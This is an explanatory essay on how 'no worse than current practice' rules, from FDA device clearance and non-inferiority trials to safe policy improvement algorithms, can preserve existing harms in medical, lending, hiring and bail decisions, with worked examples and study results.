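# How "No Worse Than Current Practice" Rules Can Preserve Existing Harms in AI Deployment

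## What a "no worse than current practice" rule is

A "no worse than current practice" rule lets an organisation adopt a new system if it performs at least as well as the one it replaces, or falls short by no more than a small amount. Drug and device regulators use such rules, companies use them before launching new versions of their software, and American discrimination law has something similar. Many AI systems now reach hospitals and workplaces this way. Every such rule needs a baseline, which the new system has to match. The baseline is often the status quo policy, meaning the decision rule in use before the change, whether people, software or both applied it. If the status quo policy does harm, a new system that does the same harm can still meet the standard.

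In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared MediAI-OA, software from the South Korean company CRESCOM that reads knee X-rays for signs of osteoarthritis. The legal ground was that the software is "substantially equivalent" to an older AI tool, DeepXray (FDA, 2026). CRESCOM had tested MediAI-OA against trained human readers, who graded each knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. The software flagged 87.6% of the knees the readers graded 2 or higher, which counts as osteoarthritis, and left 86.5% of the others unflagged.

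The scale has a weakness that such a test cannot detect. Physicians developed it decades ago in white British populations, and it explains little of why Black patients report more knee pain than others. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the American research project that supplied CRESCOM's X-rays, Black patients' pain scores are 10.6 points worse on a standard questionnaire. After adjustment for the grade, the gap is still 9.7 points, so the grade accounts for about 9% of it. The predictions of a neural network trained to predict patients' own pain reports from the X-rays account for 43% of the gap, so the images contain a good part of what the readers miss. Even if MediAI-OA agreed with the readers on every knee, Black patients would still have pain that their grades do not explain. This may affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery.

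### The five choices inside the rule

A "no worse than current practice" rule is incomplete until someone chooses the baseline, the performance measure, the margin (how much worse is still acceptable), the evidence that counts, and who has to prove what. Any of these five choices can allow an existing harm to continue.

Device law calls the baseline a "predicate", and a manufacturer may choose one that was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier product. In 2023 the maker of DeepXray named two earlier AI tools, KOALA and RBknee, as its predicates, in a filing reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics. KOALA's own predicate, in 2019, was a system for tracking vertebrae in the spine, and its maker's filing, also reproduced by Innolitics, concludes that KOALA is "as safe and effective as the predicate device". The makers of KOALA, DeepXray and MediAI-OA used different predicates, but all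 three tested their knee software against human grades of X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. KOALA and DeepXray each caught 87% of cases at grade 2 or above, and MediAI-OA caught 87.6%.

Which failures are visible depends on the performance measure. The knee tools were measured by their agreement with the readers. CRESCOM's software might have looked much weaker if it had been required to match patients' pain reports instead. An average over all patients can also hide a loss for a small group behind a gain for a large one.

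Formal rules usually allow a new system to be worse by some margin, because proving that it is not even slightly worse takes a very large sample. The European drug regulator, the EMA, gives no general figure for the margin and tells companies to justify it case by case, on both clinical and statistical grounds. Device clearances are looser. For example, CRESCOM reports that its results exceeded "predefined acceptance criteria" but does not include the criteria in its public summary.

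The evidence that regulators accept for AI devices is mostly thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023, 668 of them by the substantial-equivalence route. Manufacturers reported a randomised trial for six, an assessment of bias for 60, and the demographics of the test population for 31. Reporting has since improved slightly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5% of the public summaries for the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 give race or ethnicity. CRESCOM's summary is one of these and lists 165 Black patients among the 1,173 in its test, but it gives no accuracy figures by race, so a reader cannot tell whether the software is equally accurate for Black patients even on the old scale.

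The rule also places the burden of proof on one party, which loses if the data are inconclusive. A device maker has to show that its device is equivalent to the predicate, but nobody has to show that the predicate ever improved a patient's health. Such evidence is rare, judging by the count in the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### A cap on harm and a floor under performance

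"No worse than current practice" rules come in two forms, which are easy to confuse. A harm cap requires the new system to be "no more harmful than before", while a performance floor requires it to be "no less accurate or profitable than before".

Suppose an employer's screening software passes 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women, and the difference has nothing to do with how well they would do the job. Under a harm cap, a replacement with the same pass rates qualifies, and so does the one after that. The cap usefully stops the women's rate from falling to 40, but it gives the employer no reason to raise it. CRESCOM framed its own conclusion in these terms in its full filing, also hosted by Innolitics, which states that MediAI-OA "introduces no new risks". Any risk that came with the grading scale already existed, so it doesn't count as new.

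A performance floor need not include any measure of the difference between men and women. Suppose another vendor offers software that passes 60 men and 57 women, but its scores predict later performance reviews slightly less well than the current software's do. The floor excludes this software, so the rule not only leaves the existing harm in place but also blocks an option that would reduce it. How often this happens depends on how much loss of accuracy the floor tolerates. With no tolerance, even a trivial loss rules out software that would greatly reduce harm. It also depends on how performance is measured. If managers' reviews favour men, the software that reproduces those reviews most closely will be rated the most accurate, and part of the fairer software's apparent loss of accuracy will come from the bias in the reviews.

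An employer can impose a cap and a floor together, which permits fewer changes than either would alone. Both forms of the rule allow the employer to adopt a system that is fairer than the current one and just as accurate, but neither requires the employer to look for one.

### Why people use such rules

One good reason for a rule like this is that a new system may fail in ways nobody has yet seen, whereas the people who work with a long-running system know many of its faults. Amazon discovered in 2015 that an algorithm it had built to screen résumés, but had not used, was penalising women, according to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* in the *Harvard Law Review*. A harm cap that counted selections by sex would be a sensible guard against such a tool if the recruiters the tool was meant to replace penalised women less.

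The rule is also easy to check. Evaluators can run the old and new systems on the same cases and compare the results, without having to agree on what an ideal diagnosis or a perfectly fair hiring process would be. Under some conditions, statisticians can attach a formal guarantee to the result. Approval can also be quick. The FDA cleared KOALA on November 5, 2019, three months after receiving its application, although DeepXray took about nine months.

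A standard can also be too strict. If software had to be free of error and bias before a hospital could use it, the hospital would continue its current practice, which has both. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, make a similar argument about drugs. They say a new treatment to prevent tuberculosis may be worth having even if it works slightly less well, as long as it has a simpler schedule or fewer side effects.

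These arguments support a check on newcomers, but they do not show that the present level of harm is acceptable. It is easy to treat the check as if it settled that question.

### Non-inferiority testing

The most exact version of the rule comes from drug trials. Makers of generic drugs use equivalence tests to show that their product differs from the original by no more than a set margin in either direction. A non-inferiority test checks only that the new option is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, and needs fewer participants for the same statistical power, according to *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*. Researchers usually run these tests for ethical reasons, as the FDA explains in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). When a treatment already prevents death or irreversible injury, it would be unethical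 to give half the patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one.

In an ordinary trial the starting assumption is that the new drug has no advantage, and researchers look for evidence that it does. In a non-inferiority trial the starting assumption is that the new drug is unacceptably worse. Write C for the effect of the existing drug (the control), T for the effect of the drug under test, and M for the margin:

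- Assumption to reject: C − T ≥ M
- Claim to establish: C − T < M

Researchers choose M before the trial, then use the results to calculate a 95% confidence interval for C − T, roughly the range of differences that fits the data. The new drug passes if the upper end of that interval is below M. A small trial gives a wide interval, so a drug tested on too few patients tends to fail.

To choose M, the FDA starts with M1, the control drug's whole effect compared with placebo, which it estimates from earlier trials. If the control drug saves 10 lives in every 1,000 patients, M1 is 10, and a new drug that loses all 10 is no better than a placebo. Companies therefore usually set a smaller margin, M2, that preserves some share of the benefit. In this example, an M2 of 5 would preserve half.

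A new drug can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse than the old one. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a margin of 3 and an interval that runs from 1.5 to 2.7 in the old drug's favour. The new drug is inferior because the whole interval is above zero, but it is also non-inferior because the interval stays below 3.

Two drugs can perform alike in a trial because both work or because neither does. Since 1985, FDA regulations have therefore required companies to explain why the drugs should be considered effective in the trial, for example by citing earlier trials against placebo. "No worse" rules for AI often lack such a requirement. An employer whose new screening software does no worse than the old may have no earlier trial to cite, and the comparison alone can't show whether the two programs pick staff well or badly.

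Careless testing also helps a new product pass. Schumi and Wittes imagine a botched trial in which half the patients in each group end up on each drug, so the groups look alike whatever the drugs do. When two algorithms are compared, random mistakes in the records used as the answer key have a similar effect, because they pull the two accuracy scores closer together.

A drug trial of this kind sets a performance floor because it protects a benefit. The same arithmetic sets a harm cap if we measure a harm instead, such as the gap between two groups' error rates, and subtract the old system's figure from the new system's.

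### Disparate impact and the adverse impact ratio

American discrimination law starts from a different comparison. Disparate impact is the theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others and lacks a justification, whatever anyone intended. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, describe the usual analysis in three steps:

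1. Does the practice harm one protected group disproportionately? If not, the case ends.
2. Is the practice necessary for some legitimate, non-discriminatory need? If not, it is unlawful.
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative, a different practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity? If so, the practice is unlawful after all.

A common measure for the opening step is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection or approval rate divided by that of the comparison group. For the screening software above:

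45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

Women pass three-quarters as often as men, a ratio of 0.75. Federal hiring guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Courts disagree on whether a statistically reliable disparity must also be large enough to matter in practice. According to a count that Auerbach and colleagues cite, six federal appeals circuits favour considering practical importance in employment cases and three oppose it.

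The ratio compares one group with another, unlike a harm cap, which compares the present with the past. Software that repeats its predecessor's ratio of 0.75 therefore satisfies the cap but can still fail at the first step, even though the disparity is not new.

In an employment case, current practice gets its protection after the worker has shown a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Even an employer that does so can lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes two concerns about applying this test to AI. Employers can say that they designed the software to optimise for something the business needs, and once AI is everywhere, a worker may struggle to argue that a method without it would work as well. The result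 also depends on what counts as meeting the same need. If an alternative has to match the current system's accuracy or profit exactly, one that is less discriminatory but performs slightly worse will not qualify.

Federal enforcement is shrinking. The Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate impact discrimination cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old disparate impact guidelines for employers, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

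Auerbach and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a better alternative to an existing algorithm is available. The analyst splits the records in two, uses one part to find a candidate algorithm, and uses the other to check whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and less unequal between them, by amounts fixed beforehand. To guard against a lucky split, the analyst repeats this several times and takes the median p-value, which must fall below half the usual threshold. They applied the test to a hospital's algorithm for choosing patients for an intensive care-management programme, and found that large gains in fairness were possible with no loss of accuracy. One algorithm is little evidence of how common such improvements are, but the hospital was using this one, and a "no worse than current practice" rule would have given it no reason to switch.

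This test assumes that the current algorithm can't be improved by the stated amounts, so a critic must prove that it can, whereas a non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on those proposing the new system. Limited data favour the existing system in both tests, so an employer or hospital with few records may keep an improvable system because nobody can prove the improvement.

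## What the constraint guarantees, in mathematical terms

A non-inferiority test compares two options already chosen. Researchers in statistics and machine learning also use the "no worse" condition when choosing a decision rule. Their software searches many possible rules and can return only a rule that meets the condition. They had to state the condition exactly to do this, which makes it easier to see whom it protects.

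Let X be what the decision maker knows about a person, such as a credit history, and let π be a decision rule, which turns X into a decision. Let Y(d) be the outcome if the decision is d. The value of the rule is the average outcome when it decides every case, which Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, write as:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

E denotes an average over the population. Y can be any outcome scored as a number, such as 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not.

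Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, state the constraint in this form, apart from the letter they use for value:

V(new) ≥ V(current) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here ζ (zeta) is the margin, called M in the drug trials, and δ (delta) is the risk of error the user will accept. If δ is 0.05 and the user repeated the whole procedure many times on fresh data, at most 5% of the repeats would produce a rule that breaks the margin.

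The current rule always meets this constraint because it cannot be worse than itself, so keeping it is always allowed. The parameter δ limits the chance of replacing the current rule with a worse one, but the constraint does not limit the chance of keeping the current rule when a better one is available.

### The average, the group and the person

An invented example shows what happens when the constraint applies to each group or each person instead of the average. A lender has 2,000 creditworthy applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups, and is considering a candidate to replace its current rule. The value of a rule is the share of these applicants that it approves. (Real lenders have selective labels, meaning that they see repayment only from people they approved, so assume here that somebody knows who is creditworthy.)

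| | Current rule approves | Candidate approves | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (1,000) | 800 | 790 | −1 point |
| Group B (1,000) | 560 | 700 | +14 points |
| Both (2,000) | 1,360 (68%) | 1,490 (74.5%) | +6.5 points |

The candidate passes easily on average. When the constraint is applied by group, V(new) ≥ V(current) − ζ must hold for each one. With no margin (ζ = 0), the candidate fails because group A loses a point.

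This result is odd if the aim is to protect people from discrimination. The candidate would raise the adverse impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.89, but the group test rejects it. That prevents the loss of 10 approvals in group A at the expense of 140 additional approvals in group B.

The weakness of the average test is that it can admit a candidate that widens the gap between the groups. A rival candidate that approves 940 people in group A and 550 in group B also approves 74.5% overall, so it passes, even though group B does worse than before and the gap grows from 24 points to 39. The average test admits both candidates and the group test rejects both, so neither test selects only the one that reduces the disparity. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a guarantee for every subgroup as more equitable, but notes that it may leave less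 room to improve overall welfare.

Under the strictest version, nobody whom the current rule approves may lose approval. A looser version lets some people lose approval but limits their share. The totals do not show how many would lose it under the candidate rule. The number could be as low as 10, all in group A, or as high as 510 across both groups if the two rules favour quite different people. Neither version requires the candidate to approve any of the 640 creditworthy applicants whom the current rule refuses.

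### How the sample size changes the verdict

In practice the lender would not have these totals and would have to estimate them. Suppose it assigns 200 creditworthy applicants at random to each rule and happens to observe the true rates, 68% and 74.5%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to the next, is:

√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200 + 0.745 × 0.255 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points

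The one-sided 95% lower bound on the gain is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate:

6.5 − 1.645 × 4.5 ≈ −0.9 points

If the lender requires proven improvement, the bound has to be above zero, and the current rule stays. If it uses a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, the candidate passes on the same data because the bound only has to be above −2. With 2,000 applicants per rule, the bound rises to about +4.2 points and the candidate passes both tests.

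A margin therefore helps good candidates when data are scarce, although a series of small permitted losses can add up to a large decline.

Guarantees for groups need far more data. In the larger trial, each rule would decide about 1,000 cases from group A. The lower bound on that group's change would be about −4 points, so the candidate would fail a 2-point margin even though the true loss is 1 point. To pass, the lender would need roughly 8,800 applicants from group A under each rule. With a small minority, the lender must either leave the group out of the guarantee or reject nearly every change, including changes that would help the group.

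### Baseline bootstrapping

Safe policy improvement means choosing a new decision rule only if the data show, with high probability, that it does at least as well as the baseline. In the lender's trial, the choice is between two complete rules. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead combines the rules, departing from the baseline where there is plenty of data and copying it everywhere else.

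In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards which actions to take in a series of situations. In this case, the software cannot experiment and has only a fixed set of records from when the baseline was in use. It counts how often each action appears in each situation. If an action appears fewer times than a set threshold, the new rule must choose it exactly as often as the baseline did. The software gives all the remaining probability to the well-documented action with the best estimated results.

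Suppose a lender's staff refuse 70% of self-employed applicants with short credit histories, ask 28% for a guarantor and approve 2% outright. The records contain many refusals and many loans with guarantors, but too few outright approvals to reach the threshold. The new rule will then approve 2% outright, however well those few loans turned out, and will treat the other 98% in whichever of the other two ways looks better. If the best policy is to approve most of these applicants outright, the method cannot find it. There is little data on outright approvals because staff rarely gave them, so the rule copies past practice most closely where that practice was most one-sided. Only a much larger number of applicants would bring the approvals above the threshold.

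Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant in which the new rule may choose a poorly documented action less often than the baseline, but never more often. The mathematical guarantee does not hold for this variant, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original and usually performed better. It would be worse for the self-employed applicants, because the lender could cut outright approvals from 2% to zero but could not raise them to 3%.

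The guarantee for the original method is weaker in practice than it looks. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearrange it to show how many records the threshold must require for each combination of situation and action:

N = [32 × Vmax² ÷ (ζ² × (1 − γ)²)] × log(2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| ÷ δ)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, Vmax is an upper limit on the total reward, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Halving the margin quadruples the data needed. Take a small problem with 100 situations, four actions, a Vmax of 1 and a γ of 0.95, and ask for 90% confidence that the loss is at most 0.1. The formula then gives about 100 million records per combination. Wienhöft and colleagues prove tighter bounds, but even these require more than 10 million, which they call infeasible. Researchers therefore set the threshold by hand,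 at a level their data can reach. The method may still work well, but then the evidence that it is safe comes from experiments and not from the theorem.

Bootstrapping also assumes that the software has the baseline's probability of choosing each action, which is rarely true when people made the decisions. Simão and colleagues show that the software can instead estimate these probabilities from how often people chose each action in each situation. The margin has to widen to allow for errors in this estimate, but by less as the records grow. This makes the method usable in medicine and other fields where humans decide. But if doctors have treated two kinds of patient differently for no good reason, and the records distinguish them, the estimated baseline will include that difference, and the new rule will copy it wherever data are thin. Simão and colleagues point out that at the strictest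 setting, the software can only reproduce the baseline.

### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

Sawarni and colleagues fall back on the current rule for a different reason. Their software finds the rule that did best on the data, along with others that did nearly as well. The final rule can decide yes or no, but it abstains on cases where the best rule and one of the others give different answers. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often the final rule abstains.

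To turn this into safe policy improvement, they use the current rule for every abstention and test the resulting mixture on held-out data. They try several bonuses in turn, from 0 to 0.20, and adopt the first mixture whose lower confidence bound on the gain is above zero. Each attempt has to pass a stricter test than a single attempt would, because making several attempts raises the chance that one passes by luck.

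In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method chose a rule worse than the baseline no more than 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more cases, it also found improvements more often than the alternatives tested. With 500 or fewer, it did better when it skipped abstention and tested the rule with the best results.

Abstention makes it easier to adopt a partial improvement, because the new rule does not have to be right about everyone. The lender in the example might approve more applicants from group B where the evidence is clear and leave the other decisions to the current rule. Any bias that rule has in doubtful cases would then remain.

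### When no case ever received a different decision

Many official rules are deterministic, meaning that two people with the same facts always get the same result. If a points system flags everyone with 4 points or more, the records cannot show what would have happened to those people had they not been flagged. Standard methods for learning better rules fail here because they need cases in which similar people received different decisions.

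Ben-Michael and colleagues fill the gap with assumptions. They might assume that the effect of a flag changes only gradually as the points go up, so the outcomes of people with 3 points give some indication of how people with 4 would do without a flag. This produces a range of possible outcomes for each decision that nobody has tried. The software calculates each candidate rule's value using the worst outcomes in these ranges and picks the rule with the highest value.

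The comparison favors the current rule because all its results are in the data, so its worst-case value is its actual value. Any other rule must do better even under the most pessimistic assumptions about the cases it would change. In a numerical example where treatment helps everyone, the current rule treats people who score 10 or more. The safe rule extends treatment to those who score 4 or more and raises welfare by 2.5%. Treating everyone would raise it by 4.2%, but people with the lowest scores still get no treatment because the software cannot rule out harm to them.

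Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user sets, a rule chosen this way is worse than the current one by at most an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. The proof holds only if the assumption about untried decisions is true, and the data cannot fully confirm that assumption. The error term can also be large. With about 1,900 cases and δ at 0.1, one part of it is nearly half the largest gain or loss possible in a single case. Such formulas usually overstate the real error, but at this sample size the theorem alone guarantees little.

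### The Dane County study

They applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, consulted when deciding whether to release people before trial. The data came from an experiment with 1,891 first-arrest cases before a single judge. In 948 of them, chosen at random, the judge saw the scores and the accompanying recommendation. The judge required cash bail in 481 cases and released the others on a signature bond, a written promise to return. New violent criminal activity followed in 109 cases. The experiment varied whether the judge saw the scores, but fixed rules determined the scores themselves.

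One of the scores flags a person for risk of violence at 4 points or more. The researchers counted each flag as 1 unit of harm, for the burden of possible detention, and varied the harm assigned to a violent offence. If an offence counts as between 1 and 11 times as harmful as a flag, the safe rule raises the threshold from 4 points to 6 and removes 95% of the flags. From 11 times upwards, the threshold stays at 4. The required confidence was 80%, lower than the 95% usual in drug trials.

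So the result depends heavily on a value judgement. The method returns the existing threshold for anyone who considers a violent crime more than 11 times as bad as a flag, as many people would. The data don't show that flags prevent violence, but the method keeps them because it cannot rule this out.

When the researchers let the software change the points for each risk factor instead, the safe rule returned to the original system once the penalty for an offence was 5 times the penalty for a flag. They then applied the penalty to the judge's decision to require cash bail, which is closer to what matters to the person under arrest. The method could not certify any change as safe at any confidence level above zero. The scores had little effect on the judge or on the people released, so any benefit from changing them was too small to separate from noise.

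The last part of the system is a table that recommends release on a signature bond if two other scores, for missing court and for new crime, are both below 5, and cash bail otherwise. The method kept this table except in the extreme case where a violent offence counts as no worse than a recommendation of bail. The table had never recommended release for anyone with a 5 or a 6 on either score, so there was no evidence on how such people would behave after that recommendation. There was a little evidence on recommending bail for people with middling scores, because some of them had a high score on the other scale. As Ben-Michael and colleagues note, a new table could therefore differ from the old one only by being less lenient. But the evidence for that change was also too weak, with only two or three cases at some scores. If the table was too harsh on people with high scores, its design had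 prevented anyone from collecting the data that could show it.

### Counting the people a change would harm

All these methods protect an average, even if it is the average of one group. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a paper from September 2026, protect individuals. They imagine a treatment that benefits 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. It raises the average, so a rule that maximises V would give it to everyone. They propose to limit the harm rate, which is the probability that a person does worse under the rule than with no treatment:

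P(Y(π(X)) < Y(0)) ≤ α

Y(0) is the person's outcome without treatment, and α is the largest harm rate that the user will accept. Outcomes are either good (1) or bad (0), so a person counts as harmed if they receive the treatment and do badly but would have done well without it.

Nobody can directly observe whether treatment harms a person, because each person either gets it or does not. But the data limit how common harm can be among similar people, since the share harmed cannot exceed either the share who do badly with treatment or the share who do well without it. The software keeps the harm rate down by comparing each new person with past participants whom treatment could have harmed, namely those who were treated and did badly or were untreated and did well. It selects the new person for treatment only if few of these participants looked at least as suitable for it.

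Jin and Egami tried this on an experiment in which ChatGPT talked to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards. They set α at 2.5% and compared several rules on 667 participants:

| Rule | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
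| Their method, aiming for the most good outcomes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |

The harm estimates are upper limits, and information about each participant makes them much tighter. The overall results alone show only that treating everyone would harm at most 10% of participants, the share who did well without the treatment. The method lowers the rate of good outcomes by 2 points but reduces the estimated harm by more than a third.

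Treating no one has a harm rate of exactly zero by definition, because an untreated person's outcome is Y(0), which cannot be worse than itself. But under this rule, 17 fewer people in every 100 end up with a good outcome than if everyone had the conversation, a loss that the harm rate does not include.

The same thing happens if the lender measures harm against its current rule instead of against no treatment. The current rule refuses 440 creditworthy people in group B. A new rule that also refuses all of them harms none of them by this measure, because each is as badly off as before. A new rule that approves 439 of them but refuses one person whom the current rule approved has a harm rate above zero.

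The choice of baseline can also reveal harm caused by current practice. If a hospital routinely gives a drug that hurts some patients, and researchers take "no drug" as the baseline, the harm rate will include those patients. It leaves out only the harm that people suffer under the baseline itself, which is often the harm at issue when people are refused loans or their illnesses go untreated.

Jin and Egami also explain how to limit the harm rate within a subgroup by comparing each new person only with past participants from that subgroup. This would prevent a rule from concentrating its mistakes on one minority, but the rule could still meet the limit if it treated no one in that minority.

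### What the defence answers

The best argument for all these methods is that estimates are often wrong, so a rule that looks excellent in the data may be bad in use. Laroche and colleagues point to crop management and clinical tests, where results can take years to appear and a bad update could do irreversible damage in the meantime. The danger of choosing a bad rule is greatest when software picks the best-looking of many candidates, because some will look good by luck.

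Experiments support this. Wienhöft and colleagues tested an ordinary learning method, which optimises against the data, on three simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions for each amount of data. In all three, its worst runs performed well below the baseline at several data sizes, while methods that copied the baseline in uncertain cases were more reliable. Jin and Egami's method kept the harm rate within a 10% limit in simulations they designed to make harm as common as the data allowed, while three rival methods far exceeded that limit.

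This is a good reason not to replace a working system on the strength of a small study. But the constraint accounts only for what people might lose through a change, not for what they lose under a bad current rule, which can stay in effect for years. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their safe rule may perform much worse than the best possible rule, and that the gap depends on how much the data leave unknown.

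The methods described here mostly take the records as given instead of collecting the missing data, although Laroche and colleagues mention that it may be better to keep trying poorly documented actions when software learns from successive batches of data. A lender with a 2-point margin could collect some by approving a random 2% of the people it now refuses. If every outcome scores between 0 and 1, changing the decision for 2% of applicants cannot lower the average by more than 0.02, or 2 points, so the lender would still be certain of meeting the constraint on average. In time it would have the records it needs to judge whether those refusals were right. But the constraint does not require this trial, and a lender that never runs one can keep meeting the constraint indefinitely.

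## Choosing the comparator: people, existing software or the best available option

The lender in the last section had only one current rule to compare its candidate with. Most organisations could choose among several comparators, and the same tool can pass against one and fail against another. Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads chest X-rays for lung cancer, and the software misses 12 cancers out of 100. With invented figures and no margin, the verdicts might be:

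| Comparator | Cancers missed per 100 | Does the new software pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's average radiologist | 15 | Yes |
| Its best radiologist | 8 | No |
| The software it already uses | 11 | No |
| No reading at all | 100 | Yes |
| Best feasible option: the new software plus a radiologist's check | 6 | No |

If the standard is the average radiologist, software may miss 15 cancers in 100, even if a few poor readers account for most of the misses in that average. A hospital that requires software to match the best radiologist will reject a program that falls short, and leave many patients with radiologists who miss more cancers than the program does.

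A hospital that compares the new software with its existing software accepts the 11 cancers the existing software misses, much as a device maker accepts the faults of its predicate device. Comparing the new software with no reading at all sets a standard that almost any software would meet. That comparison makes sense for a remote clinic without a radiologist, but this hospital has several.

The best feasible option is the most demanding of these comparators. Under it, a missed cancer is acceptable only if no option the hospital could afford would have caught it. But somebody has to identify the best option and decide what the hospital can afford, and people will disagree about both. Organisations prefer the other comparators partly because they are easier to identify. Organisations may also prefer a comparator they can beat, and companies often choose their own. The online lender Upstart,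 for example, chose to compare its model with traditional lending.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with a strong form of current practice. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

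The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that are diagnosed before the next screening is due or within two years of the last one. The AI method would pass if the data ruled out a rate 20% higher than the control group's. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

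| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI method passed. It would have failed on the same data with a 15% margin. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer reports the 12% difference as a reduction.

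The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, and false alarms were about equally common in both groups. The gain held across age groups and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). How much the women benefited is less clear. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the rest may be slow-growing tumours that would have appeared after the two years or never caused trouble, and some of the difference may be chance.

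Even double reading has known failures. By one estimate, radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The trial had no third group in which two radiologists with AI support read every mammogram. This approach might have found still more cancers, but without the 44% cut in reading workload that the researchers reported earlier. The trial therefore supports replacing ordinary double reading with the AI method, but it doesn't show whether this is the best way to use the software.

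The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the comparison might come out differently where readers have less experience. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the result holds for each racial group.

### The case for a human baseline

People also make biased decisions, and the bias is often hard to prove. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, analyses data in which judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to set money bail for Black defendants than for white ones. A court that rejects software for not being perfectly fair leaves bail decisions to judges.

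In Britain, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) found that the risk of algorithms encoding human bias is well established, but that it is much less clear whether they are more biased than the people they replace. The review recommends "a consistent bar of fairness" for both. That bar could be higher than current human practice. A court, for example, could require both judges and software to do better than judges do now. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* finds that more than 80% of the American bills it surveys on AI discrimination regulate what the systems produce, and treats this as a reason to revisit the standard for human decisions too.

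### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared software with judges, using the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained software to predict that risk from details such as the charge and criminal record, but not race. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the software placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court.

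Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Cases in New York are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since these defendants' behaviour was on record. They then simulated jailing some of this group, riskiest first, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

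The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an additional 6.6% of all defendants compared with the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of additional defendants in order of the software's predicted risk would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. Matching the judges' 9.9% reduction would have required jailing only an additional 2.8% of defendants.

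A second simulation let the software make every decision, including releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges had released. In the final figures from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), the software could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without more missed court dates. Because judges may have seen warning signs that the records lack, the researchers also tested the extreme assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. More than half of the reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained.

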